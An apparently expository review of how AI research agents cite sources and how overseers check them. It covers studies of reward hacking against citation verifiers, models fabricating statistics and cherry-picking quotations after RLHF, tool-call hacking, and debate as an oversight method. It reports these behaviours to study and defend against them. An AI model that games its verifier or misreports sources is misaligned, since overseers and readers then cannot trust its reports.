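Human checkers tend to defer to a model when they know that it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants first answered alone, then questioned an older GPT model and could revise their answers. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its initial answer was right on three of the four.

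Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its initial answer. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer rose more when it was right (about 4.5-fold) than when it was wrong (about 2.2-fold), but talking to a mistaken model still tended to make people more confident in its mistake.

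Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong. Those cases matter most in a source check, so the result deserves a test planned in advance.

In a second experiment, which was closer to checking a report, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

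These experiments tested people's ability to judge whether an answer was true, not whether a cited passage supported a claim. The participants in the first experiment were recruited from an online platform and worked outside their field, and the models are now old. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods and settings they tried. An overseer with the source open is better placed to judge. But if she has just passed 15 pairs in a row, she may expect the sixteenth to pass too, and a verifier's report that it found the supporting words could strengthen that expectation. None of the experiments tested this combination.

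### Why uneven errors are not evidence of strategy

Suppose the overseer audits the school report thoroughly and finds that most of its distortions come from long evaluations, which she rarely reads in full. An honest agent would also make more mistakes with these, because a long evaluation with its main qualification on page 60 is hard to summarise for the same reason that it is hard to check. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the agent hid distortions where she was unlikely to look.

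More searching can also make citations less reliable even when the checks stay the same, as Onweller and colleagues found when they raised the limit on tool calls. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline in reliability came between 2 and 10 calls, so even a modest difference in search depth can matter. If an agent searched briefly for the programme's history but at length for its effects, the section on effects, which contains the decisive claims, could have far more errors.

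Length has a weaker effect. Singha Roy and colleagues found that longer reports from the same system tended to contain slightly more smoothing, but the correlation averaged only 0.12 and wasn't significant for any single system. Systems that cited more documents also tended to smooth more, but within a system the number of documents made almost no difference. Comparing systems can therefore suggest a cause that doesn't show up in reports from a single system.

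Errors can also be uneven without any intent to deceive, because a model may not read every page it cites. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so it presumably relied on search results or memory for the rest. An overseer would expect more mistakes about the unopened pages, whether or not she checks them. But opening few pages can't fully explain smoothing, because Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least.

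Checking can also create the pattern by itself. An agent's draft might contain ten citations to unrelated sources and ten to the wrong page of the right source. If a verifier with GPT-5's detection rates for court opinions checks the draft and someone corrects whatever it flags, almost all the unrelated sources will disappear, while four or five wrong pages will remain. The remaining errors closely match the verifier's weakness, although the agent made both kinds equally often and never responded to the verifier. If developers train the agent on the verifier's verdicts, however, its habits can change to fit what the verifier misses.

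None of the studies cited so far shows a model changing where it distorts sources in response to an audit pattern. Onweller and colleagues varied the depth of the search but applied the same checks throughout. Wang and colleagues planted the errors themselves, as did Verma. Singha Roy and colleagues scored finished reports. To show that a model responds to the audit, researchers would have to change which pairs get checked, keep the questions and sources the same, and see whether the distortions move.

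## Does training against source checks teach models to misrepresent sources?

Training against source checks can teach a model to misrepresent sources if distorted citations score higher than faithful ones. In experiments with similar rewards, models have become better at satisfying a checker without becoming better at the task. None of the experiments in this section trained a model to write long reports while checking a sample of its citations, so they are indirect evidence about that case.

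### How a reward reinforces a distortion

Suppose developers want the agent that wrote the school report to cite better. They have it write eight reports on the same question, and a verifier scores how well the quoted passages in each report support its claims. They then adjust the model to make it more likely to write reports like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write ones like those that scored below it. They repeat this with many other questions.

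Two of the eight reports quote the sentence about large reading gains but leave out the paragraph about pupils outside the programme, and they score 0.9. The other six include both findings and score 0.8, because the verifier treats the qualification as weaker support. Since 0.9 is above the average of 0.825, training makes the omission more common in the next round, although the developers meant to reward only support.

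Even a tiny scoring advantage can have this effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average score from each report's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In this group, the clipped reports are about 1.7 standard deviations above the average and the faithful ones about 0.6 below it. Those figures would be the same if the clipped reports had scored 0.81 instead of 0.9. Real reports differ in many other ways that also affect their scores, so the effect would usually be weaker.

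Developers can get a similar result without training, by generating many reports and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of an agent's reports contain a distortion that makes the verifier score them above all others. A batch of 64 then has a 47% chance of containing at least one such report, which would be kept. If 5% do, the chance is 96%, so selection can make a rare accidental distortion the usual output.

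### WebGPT's warning

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) described this risk in *WebGPT*, one of the first systems to search the web and cite what it found. They trained the language model GPT-3 to use a text-based browser, copy extracts from web pages and write an answer based on them. Human labellers compared pairs of answers along with their references, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. Labellers preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by people using the same browser.

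Labellers could rely on the references instead of doing their own research, but the model had chosen which references they saw. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if these did not fairly represent the evidence. A labeller who saw the six favourable studies of the reading programme would have had no reason to mark the answer down for omitting the other 14.

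"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" warned that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources it expected people to find convincing, even if they didn't fairly reflect the evidence, and reported early signs of this. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, and the question's stance seemed to influence its answers. These signs are compatible with the warning, but they don't show that the reward caused the behaviour, because a model could also learn to go along with a question from ordinary text.

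Nakano and colleagues also described how a model could learn an elaborate deception by accident. If it had access to web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. Even if no human had demonstrated this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour once the model stumbled on it. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, since it could only send search queries and follow existing links.

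### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to maximize a reward that imitates human ratings. People evaluated a model's output from before and after this training, without being told which version had produced it.

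In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 to read it all. One version of the training reward was modeled on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

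In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The training reward imitated this by giving full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The full benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem.

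| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed. Training raised evaluators' acceptance rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin flip.

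The model also fabricated evidence before training, but what it made up was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. Evaluators found its fabrications more convincing after training. For instance, when the trained model argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals, it presented invented statistics as quotations. One evaluator agreed with it because of the "statement and statistics". Searching the passage for the quoted words would probably have exposed the fabrication.

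The models also cherry-picked real fragments of the passage to support wrong answers. Wen and colleagues note that this was hard to catch, even for evaluators who checked the fragments against the passage. They describe such cases but don't count them, so the study doesn't show whether training made cherry-picking more common.

The programming task is closer to a spot check, because the reward depended on only a few of the available tests. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after training they could pass all three to five tests that the evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

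This reward always used the two simplest tests. Drawing two tests at random would have given the harder cases a chance of being checked too, though Wen and colleagues did not try this. A source check that always picks the easiest pairs also leaves the harder ones unchecked.

The models in the study were small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under severe time pressure. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers who spot-check a few outputs may miss this problem because the outputs can mislead them too.

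### Invented references before and after training

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Naboulsi studied citations to outside works, comparing models at different stages of development. A base model has learned only to continue text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, train it on preferences between answers and, in some cases, apply reinforcement learning.

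Naboulsi asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. The versions were a base model and three later stages from each of three model families. They had no search tool, so they had to produce any references from memory.

On questions whose sources exist but are obscure, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for models at the final stage of training. With three more models included, the rise was smaller, from 8.1% to 44.8%. The base models' rate is low partly because they rarely cite anything. One base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final model from the same family.

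Most of the increase came before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on example answers alone multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 10 relative to the base models, and the figure was about 17 after each of the two later stages. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the examples and doesn't reward the model's own output. The model may learn what a well-referenced answer looks like without learning the references. This weakens the case that a training reward caused most of the increase, although developers may have chosen the example answers partly because they looked well supported.

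Fabrication also depended heavily on the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. In base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they mostly stopped citing. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 with the three extra models included. Not all base models showed the fall, since one of the extra models, a Qwen base model, responded like the post-trained ones.

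Post-trained models fabricated 28 points less when asked for a long answer, with no mention of sources, than when asked for citations, so length alone cannot explain the effect. Part of the effect comes from models giving more citations when asked, since each citation is another chance to invent something.

Naboulsi predicted that if fabrication were a rewarded habit, it would rise more steeply on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest. It rose about as steeply on those questions as on questions with well-known sources. The original experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With the three extra models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

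Naboulsi also tested whether a reward that doesn't check if sources exist would favour the models that fabricate more. A simple preference model scored answers only on surface features, such as the number and format of citations. It preferred the post-trained answer to the base model's answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and most of those pairs were ties. A reward for citing more would therefore have favoured the models that invented more references, but there was little sign that more scholarly-looking references gave any further advantage.

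The verdict was only "possibly, but not proven" because the study never changed the reward. A model that simply follows instructions would also invent references if asked for sources it couldn't recall. Naboulsi states the study does not test strategic deception.

Naboulsi's study also doesn't show how models misuse real sources. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they did not support, but the language model judge never labeled a citation that way. In a sample with extra fabrications, the judge found 78% of the ones Naboulsi had identified by hand. The absolute rates are therefore rough, and the differences between models and prompts are more reliable.

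### When the verifier gives too much credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the verifier that checks answers. The verifier compares each answer with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The reward is the weight of the criteria the verifier judges to be met, divided by the total weight.

The researchers trained the same small Qwen model separately on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained it once with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other training settings the same. Three more capable models then judged the answers independently, and their judgments did not affect the reward.

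The exploitation rate measures how far the model was exploiting the verifier's mistakes. It considers the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and is the share of these, by weight, that all three independent judges rejected. If an answer gained credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the judges unanimously rejected four, the rate would be 40%.

With the weaker verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept climbing while the independent judges' scores levelled off. Larger Qwen models showed the same growth in exploitation on medical questions. With the stronger verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

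A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Before training, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria. By the end of training, the judges rejected most of the credits newly gained by the model being trained. The two figures have different denominators, but they show how much a model can come to rely on a verifier's mistakes.

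Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 incorrect credits, and similar mistakes could occur in a source check:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, much like a source that supports only half of a compound claim.
- In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. A source checker could similarly assume that a quotation contains a qualification or a reason that is only in the claim.
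- In 29%, the verifier accepted a related idea or the right general topic. This resembles approving a citation because the page covers the right subject.

The weaker verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The model gained more credit through the same kinds of mistake and did not seem to move on to new kinds of exploitation.

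Even a good verifier can only apply the criteria in the rubric. Judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger verifier to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Judges from the same three model families who had no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.10 for relevance.

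The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and about 9% to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Training improved performance on the first group of criteria and slightly worsened it on the second. Answers also became longer, with more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether a different balance of criteria would have prevented the decline.

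A reward for citation support is similarly unbalanced if it credits every supporting passage but doesn't penalize omitted counterevidence. To correct this, developers would have to add a criterion for balance and give the verifier a way to find the studies the model left out.

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that doesn't need outside judges. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without it. The gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker verifier, the gap stopped narrowing or widened partway through training, at about the point where the independent judges' scores peaked. The training reward gave no such warning. Each version of the experiment had only one training run, so developers would need to test the method further before relying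 on it to decide when to stop training.

### Searches that don't inform the answer

A research agent can also earn a reward for searching without using what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this "tool-call hacking". In a typical setup, the reward combines the correctness of the final answer with whether the agent followed the required format:

*R* = *λ* × *R*_format + (1 − *λ*) × *R*_answer

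Here *λ* sets how much the format counts. Neither part depends on whether the answer came from the retrieved text. An agent could search, ignore the results, answer from memory and still receive full marks.

Ma and colleagues trained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. Web searches eventually made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and only 3.2% opened pages. The search tool returned titles, addresses and short snippets, so the agent rarely saw the context around a snippet. This would be a serious weakness in a report writer, because an unopened page may contain a qualification that changes a quotation's meaning.

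In another test, the researchers replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. The researchers say they saw this behaviour consistently, but they give one example and no rate.

The paper's remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, rewards the agent for showing that its reasoning depends on the evidence. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and, if so, which ones it used. One part of the reward checks that this statement is consistent and that the cited items exist. An agent could pass that check by citing a random item, so another part tests whether its judgment changes when the evidence does.

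For this test, the training program randomly picks one of the steps in which the agent's statement passed the first check. If the agent said the results helped, the program replaces the cited text with unrelated material and measures how likely the agent is to say "yes" now. The reward is the fall in that probability, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 gives the agent a reward of 0.5.

This is a random spot check built into training. Unlike an ordinary source check, it tests for evidence that the agent used the source, so a relevant citation added for appearance would not be enough. Testing two steps instead of one made training more stable and improved final performance.

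There is also a version for results that the agent called unhelpful, in which the program replaces one result with a generated snippet that is relevant to the question but not necessarily true. It then rewards the agent for becoming more likely to call the results helpful. This could teach an agent to value text for being on topic, reinforcing the mistake that source checkers already tend to make. Ma and colleagues do not report testing for this side effect.

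A further part of the reward combines two scores, one for whether the cited evidence supports the final answer and one for whether the answer is correct. The weight on support is

*α* = 1/(1 + exp(−*κ*(*τ* − *c*)))

where *c* is a running average of the agent's correctness, *τ* is a threshold and *κ* controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With illustrative values of *τ* = 0.5 and *κ* = 10, support counts for 88% of this part of the reward when the agent's average correctness is 0.3, but only 12% when it is 0.7. An agent that has become good at finding correct answers therefore loses less for supporting them badly, although the other parts of the reward still apply.

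Agents trained with Proof-of-Use used a wider range of tools and answered more accurately. On the two question sets used for training, they scored 67.2 and 78.0 out of 100, compared with 61.7 and 67.4 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. The questions had short answers, so the results don't show whether the method would keep a long report faithful to its sources. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judged support during training, so an agent trained for longer might learn to exploit its mistakes here too.

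### Error, habit or planning

The best evidence that models learn this habit because it is rewarded comes from experiments that changed the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the verifier, and the amount of exploitation changed with it. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that flaws in the original rewards caused much of the harm, since reinforcement learning produced less of it when the reward was accurate.

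The results of Ma and colleagues are also consistent with a habit that training rewarded, because the reward they first used gave DeepResearcher no incentive to read pages closely. But their own agent differed in more than its reward, since it first learned from examples written by GPT-5 in the new format. Those examples alone produced a much weaker agent, so the later training clearly mattered. However, the comparison with DeepResearcher doesn't isolate the reward's effect on how the agents used evidence.

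Ordinary error explains more of Naboulsi's findings. A model that has learned to provide references but cannot recall the right ones will invent some, even if training never rewarded invention. WebGPT's early signs could also come from habits the model picked up from ordinary text before anyone rewarded its answers.

None of these experiments shows planning. Simple tests tend to resemble each other, so code written to pass one would often pass the next, even if the model had not anticipated its evaluators. This could explain the programs that passed unseen tests.

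Naboulsi found that the internal activity of one small model differed between real and invented citations. A classifier trained on that activity ranked an invented citation as more suspicious than a real one about 89% of the time. The signal could help developers detect fabrication, but it doesn't show that the model knew a reference was fake or used that knowledge to mislead anyone. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations. A method for detecting deliberately trained deception also failed when Wen and colleagues applied it to their own models.

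The closest result to planning that Naboulsi discusses comes from outside citation research. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 tasks chosen because their rewards were easy to exploit. They flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes, and the bad behaviour spread well beyond the training tasks. Yet in many standard alignment tests, the model appeared as well behaved as before. The experiment did not test how the model used sources, but if a report-writing model developed the same tendency, its reasoning might refer to the checker even when its citations looked normal.

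## Is it easier to verify where a claim comes from than whether it is true?

It is usually easier to verify where a claim comes from than whether it is true. One passage can show that a source contains certain words, but the truth of a claim may depend on evidence that the report never mentions. Judging whether a source supports a claim falls between the two in difficulty. For example, an overseer who knows nothing about reading research can open the evaluation of a reading programme's largest trial, find the quoted sentence and read the pages around it, but she can't settle in an afternoon whether the programme works.

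Researchers have built training methods and checking tools that rely on this difference. These save a lot of work, but a claim that passes them can still be false or one-sided. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second model argues against the first and quotes what the first left out.

### Matching the words and judging the support

Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT collect references to spare its labellers "a difficult and subjective process of independent research", which often requires expertise even with a search engine.

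Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, divided the work between a program and people. Their model, GopherCite, answers a question and supports the answer with one quotation from a page found through Google. The program keeps the quotation exact by letting the model quote only text that appears in the source. Without this constraint, the model's quotations were exact about 75% of the time.

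Human raters then read the question, the answer and the quotation, and judge whether the answer is a plausible reply and whether the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true. The best version of the model gave answers that raters found both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. When the model could decline the roughly one-third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to 90% and 80%.

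One comparison shows that people can judge whether evidence supports an answer separately from whether the answer is correct. Menick and colleagues paired answers already marked as correct with different evidence from the same Wikipedia article. Raters approved 83.5% when the evidence was a paragraph chosen by a person, but 3.5% when it was a random sentence. However, a random sentence is much easier to reject than a relevant one that leaves out a qualification.

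*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes Quote-Tuning, a method that trains a model to quote Wikipedia more, without human ratings. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program measures what share of each answer's 25-character sequences appear in Wikipedia. The program then pairs answers of similar length, and training teaches the model to prefer the one that quotes more. For a small Llama 2 model, the average share rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on factual questions and from 25.7% to 59.2% when the model had to continue an article.

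The check is fast because it only looks up whether the words appear somewhere in Wikipedia. It doesn't identify the page, and the score ignores whether a quotation is complete or useful. If the trusted collection included the second evaluation of the reading programme, a model could earn full marks for quoting "Reading scores rose in the pilot school" even if it left out the finding in the next sentence that the effect vanished in the full trial.

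The layout of a report can also make checking easier. An agent could quote the source first, name the person who wrote the passage and link straight to it, then give its own interpretation separately. A simple program could confirm the wording of the quote, and the overseer could quickly compare it with the interpretation. This works well when a source states the fact in a quotable form, but less well for the conclusion of the school report, because no single sentence in the 20 studies sums them all up.

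### Checking one claim at a time

It is easier to judge whether a source supports a long text when a checker splits the text into small parts. George and Stuhlmüller (2023) tested this at Elicit, a research software company, in *Factored Verification*. Their method breaks a summary into claims, has a language model estimate the probability that the source supports each one, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate the chance that the source supports the whole summary. If a summary has 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are supported is about 36%.

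The method tests whether the source provided supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. George and Stuhlmüller call a claim hallucinated if that source does not support it, even if other sources do. For example, a summary might say that a city introduced a transport policy for environmental reasons. If the source describes only how the city carried out the policy, the claim counts as hallucinated even if it is true.

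On a benchmark in which half the summaries contained a subtle error, GPT-4 classified 76.2% correctly when the summaries were split into claims, barely more than the 75.5% it reached by reasoning step by step about each summary as a whole. Splitting helped the weaker ChatGPT more. It classified 71.2% correctly when it checked each claim separately, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims at once.

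George and Stuhlmüller also applied the method to summaries of scientific abstracts and checked about a hundred verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict and with 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Elicit's *Factored Verification*, a shorter account of the work, reports that in a small sample, people at first missed more than half of the real errors and noticed them only after reading the model's reasoning. Non-expert contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims.

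The errors were often slight. A summary might exaggerate a finding, credit two papers with a result from one, or report a study's aim as its outcome. One summary stated that some family doctors had secured shorter waiting times for their patients, but the cited abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they did. The checker rejected the claim, although the full paper might have confirmed it. Giving a checker only the abstract reduces its work, but the checker can then judge only whether the abstract supports a claim, not whether the full paper does.

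These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that judging whether a source supports a claim is easier than researching a whole subject only because there is less to read. It still takes close attention and some knowledge of the field.

### What one passage cannot settle

How much work a statement takes to verify depends on whether a single passage can confirm it, refute it or do neither.

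| Statement | What it takes to confirm | What it takes to refute |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation contains this sentence | One passage | A search of the document |
| Nothing in the evaluation undercuts the claim | The whole document | One passage |
| No trial found that the programme failed | Every trial | One trial |
| Most trials favour the programme | A count of the trials | A count of the trials |

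Software can confirm or refute the statement in the first row. Confirming the statements in the next two rows requires an exhaustive search, but one counterexample is enough to refute either. Even a complete list of trials would not fully settle the last row, because someone must also judge which side each trial favours. Whether the programme works is harder still to determine, since some trials deserve more weight than others.

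Menick and colleagues give two examples of the same limits. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" with quotations, a model would have to go through every president's occupations. No brief quotation could support "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". The claim that the evidence favours the reading programme is like the claim about plants, because it describes a whole collection of studies rather than any single one.

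A citation is also weaker evidence that a claim is true when the writer could choose which source to cite. Suppose the programme does not work, but each of 20 trials has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by accident. If the overseer names one trial in advance, it will probably show no benefit. But there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 shows a benefit, and an agent looking for support can cite that one accurately.

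Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the programme works. A favourable result from the trial named in advance is then 16 times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't. An agent that picks the best of the 20 trials is almost certain to find a favourable one if the programme works, but it also has the 64% chance of finding one if it doesn't. Its citation is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't. The source check gives the same result in both cases, even though the citation of the trial named in advance is much stronger evidence that the programme works.

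On contested questions, a report can also mislead by accurately quoting one side and presenting its view as settled, or by presenting a majority opinion as fact. Menick and colleagues doubt that technical methods alone can deal with this.

### Supported answers that were not true

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception, show that an answer can be supported by a quotation without being true. When raters saw the quotations, they found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. When they judged the same answers without the quotations, using the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

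Almost all of GopherCite's answers were informative, but only 22.4% were truthful. So at least 36.9% of all its answers, or about 62% of the supported ones, were supported but not truthful. The original model without citations gave truthful answers more often (31.0%) but informative answers less often. Part of its advantage in truthfulness may come from vague answers, since the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful.

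When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked this as supported. In another example, it said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books and cited a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

These examples exaggerate the gap between support and truth. A slogan, read in context, is not a good reason to believe that a drink makes wings grow, so a careful source check should have rejected the answer. Menick and colleagues note that the raters' instructions referred to truth, but that the training data did not cover satire, metaphor or fiction. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims were not literally true. A clearer example would be a page that sincerely repeats a misconception, because even a perfect judge of support would then pass a false claim.

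Menick and colleagues also identify a deeper problem with requiring a quotation for every answer. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a model that must quote a source can support the false answer with the slogan but has nothing to support the true one. By contrast, when someone asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it found an article debunking the myth that people use only 10%. The requirement therefore favours claims that someone has written down.

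Citing sources does not always lead to such poor results. Nakano and colleagues reported that 75% of WebGPT's answers on the same benchmark were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 without browsing. Quote-Tuning raised the Llama model's combined score for truth and informativeness from 46.6% to 51.5%, although no part of its reward measured truth. The Quote-Tuning researchers attribute this gain to Wikipedia's quality. If so, quoting helped because the source was reliable, and the same method would presumably teach a model to repeat the errors of a worse source. The three systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

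### An opponent who quotes what is missing

A single unfavourable trial refutes the claim that there were none, but someone has to find it. In debate, an opposing AI model has that job. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend different answers, and a judge who knows less than the models decides between them. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

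For the school report, a second agent would argue that the programme does not work. When the first agent quotes "Reading scores rose in the pilot school", the second can quote "In the full trial, the effect vanished." The overseer needs to read only two sentences, and software can confirm that both are in the evaluation.

This also reduces the number of pairs the overseer has to check. A random check of 20 of a report's 200 pairs would probably miss all four distortions, but an opponent that has found one can point to it, and the overseer then has to check only that pair. If the accusation is false, she has wasted one check. The gain depends on whether the opponent can recognise the distortion and will report it.

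Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people as both debaters and judges. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science fiction story and had one correct and one incorrect answer. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could not.

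Both debaters wrote an opening statement, then took turns responding. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. The system highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be correct and could either stop or accept a small penalty to continue. Judges scored best by reporting their true beliefs.

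For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single expert, the consultant. The consultant had to argue for the correct answer half the time and for the incorrect one the other half. Consultancy resembles reading a cited report, because one party chooses which evidence to show and the judge or reader cannot see the rest.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same source of stories but had language models argue. Their debates had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total. A tool marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive.

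The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer in the two experiments. The 2023 rows come from Michael and colleagues and the 2024 rows from Khan and colleagues.

| Year | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% |

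Debate beat consultancy in three of the four comparisons, and the small difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It often repeated quotations, and judges rated it worse than people at answering the opponent's arguments. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy with it safer than consultancy with a skilled person.

Exact quotations alone did not protect the judges. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants supplied an average of 402 characters of new quoted text per round, more than the 362 that two human debaters supplied together, but judges did worse with consultants. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent who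 knew the story could produce that evidence without being asked.

Debate still fails when the honest side argues badly. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had not presented important evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that poorly chosen quotations were a common reason for mistakes. In a quarter of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after the first round, leaving no time for a rebuttal.

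Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If developers train a model to please readers and this makes it more persuasive, its reports could worsen readers' judgement unless someone equally persuasive argues the other side.

### Where debate helps less

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their nine tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were language models, mostly weaker than the debaters.

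Debate again beat consultancy on every task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because half the time the consultant argues for the wrong answer and no one defends the right one. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had the judge answer alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, judges did better with a debate than when they answered alone without the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

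Judges who could read the article themselves did better than those who relied on a debate about it. An overseer should therefore read a ten-page source herself if she has time, and use debate only for material she can't get through.

In another version of the experiment, the models chose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only a consultant were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent arguing against the consultant, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they rejected right ones slightly more often too. This result is probably the most relevant to cited reports, because a deep research agent also chooses its own conclusion.

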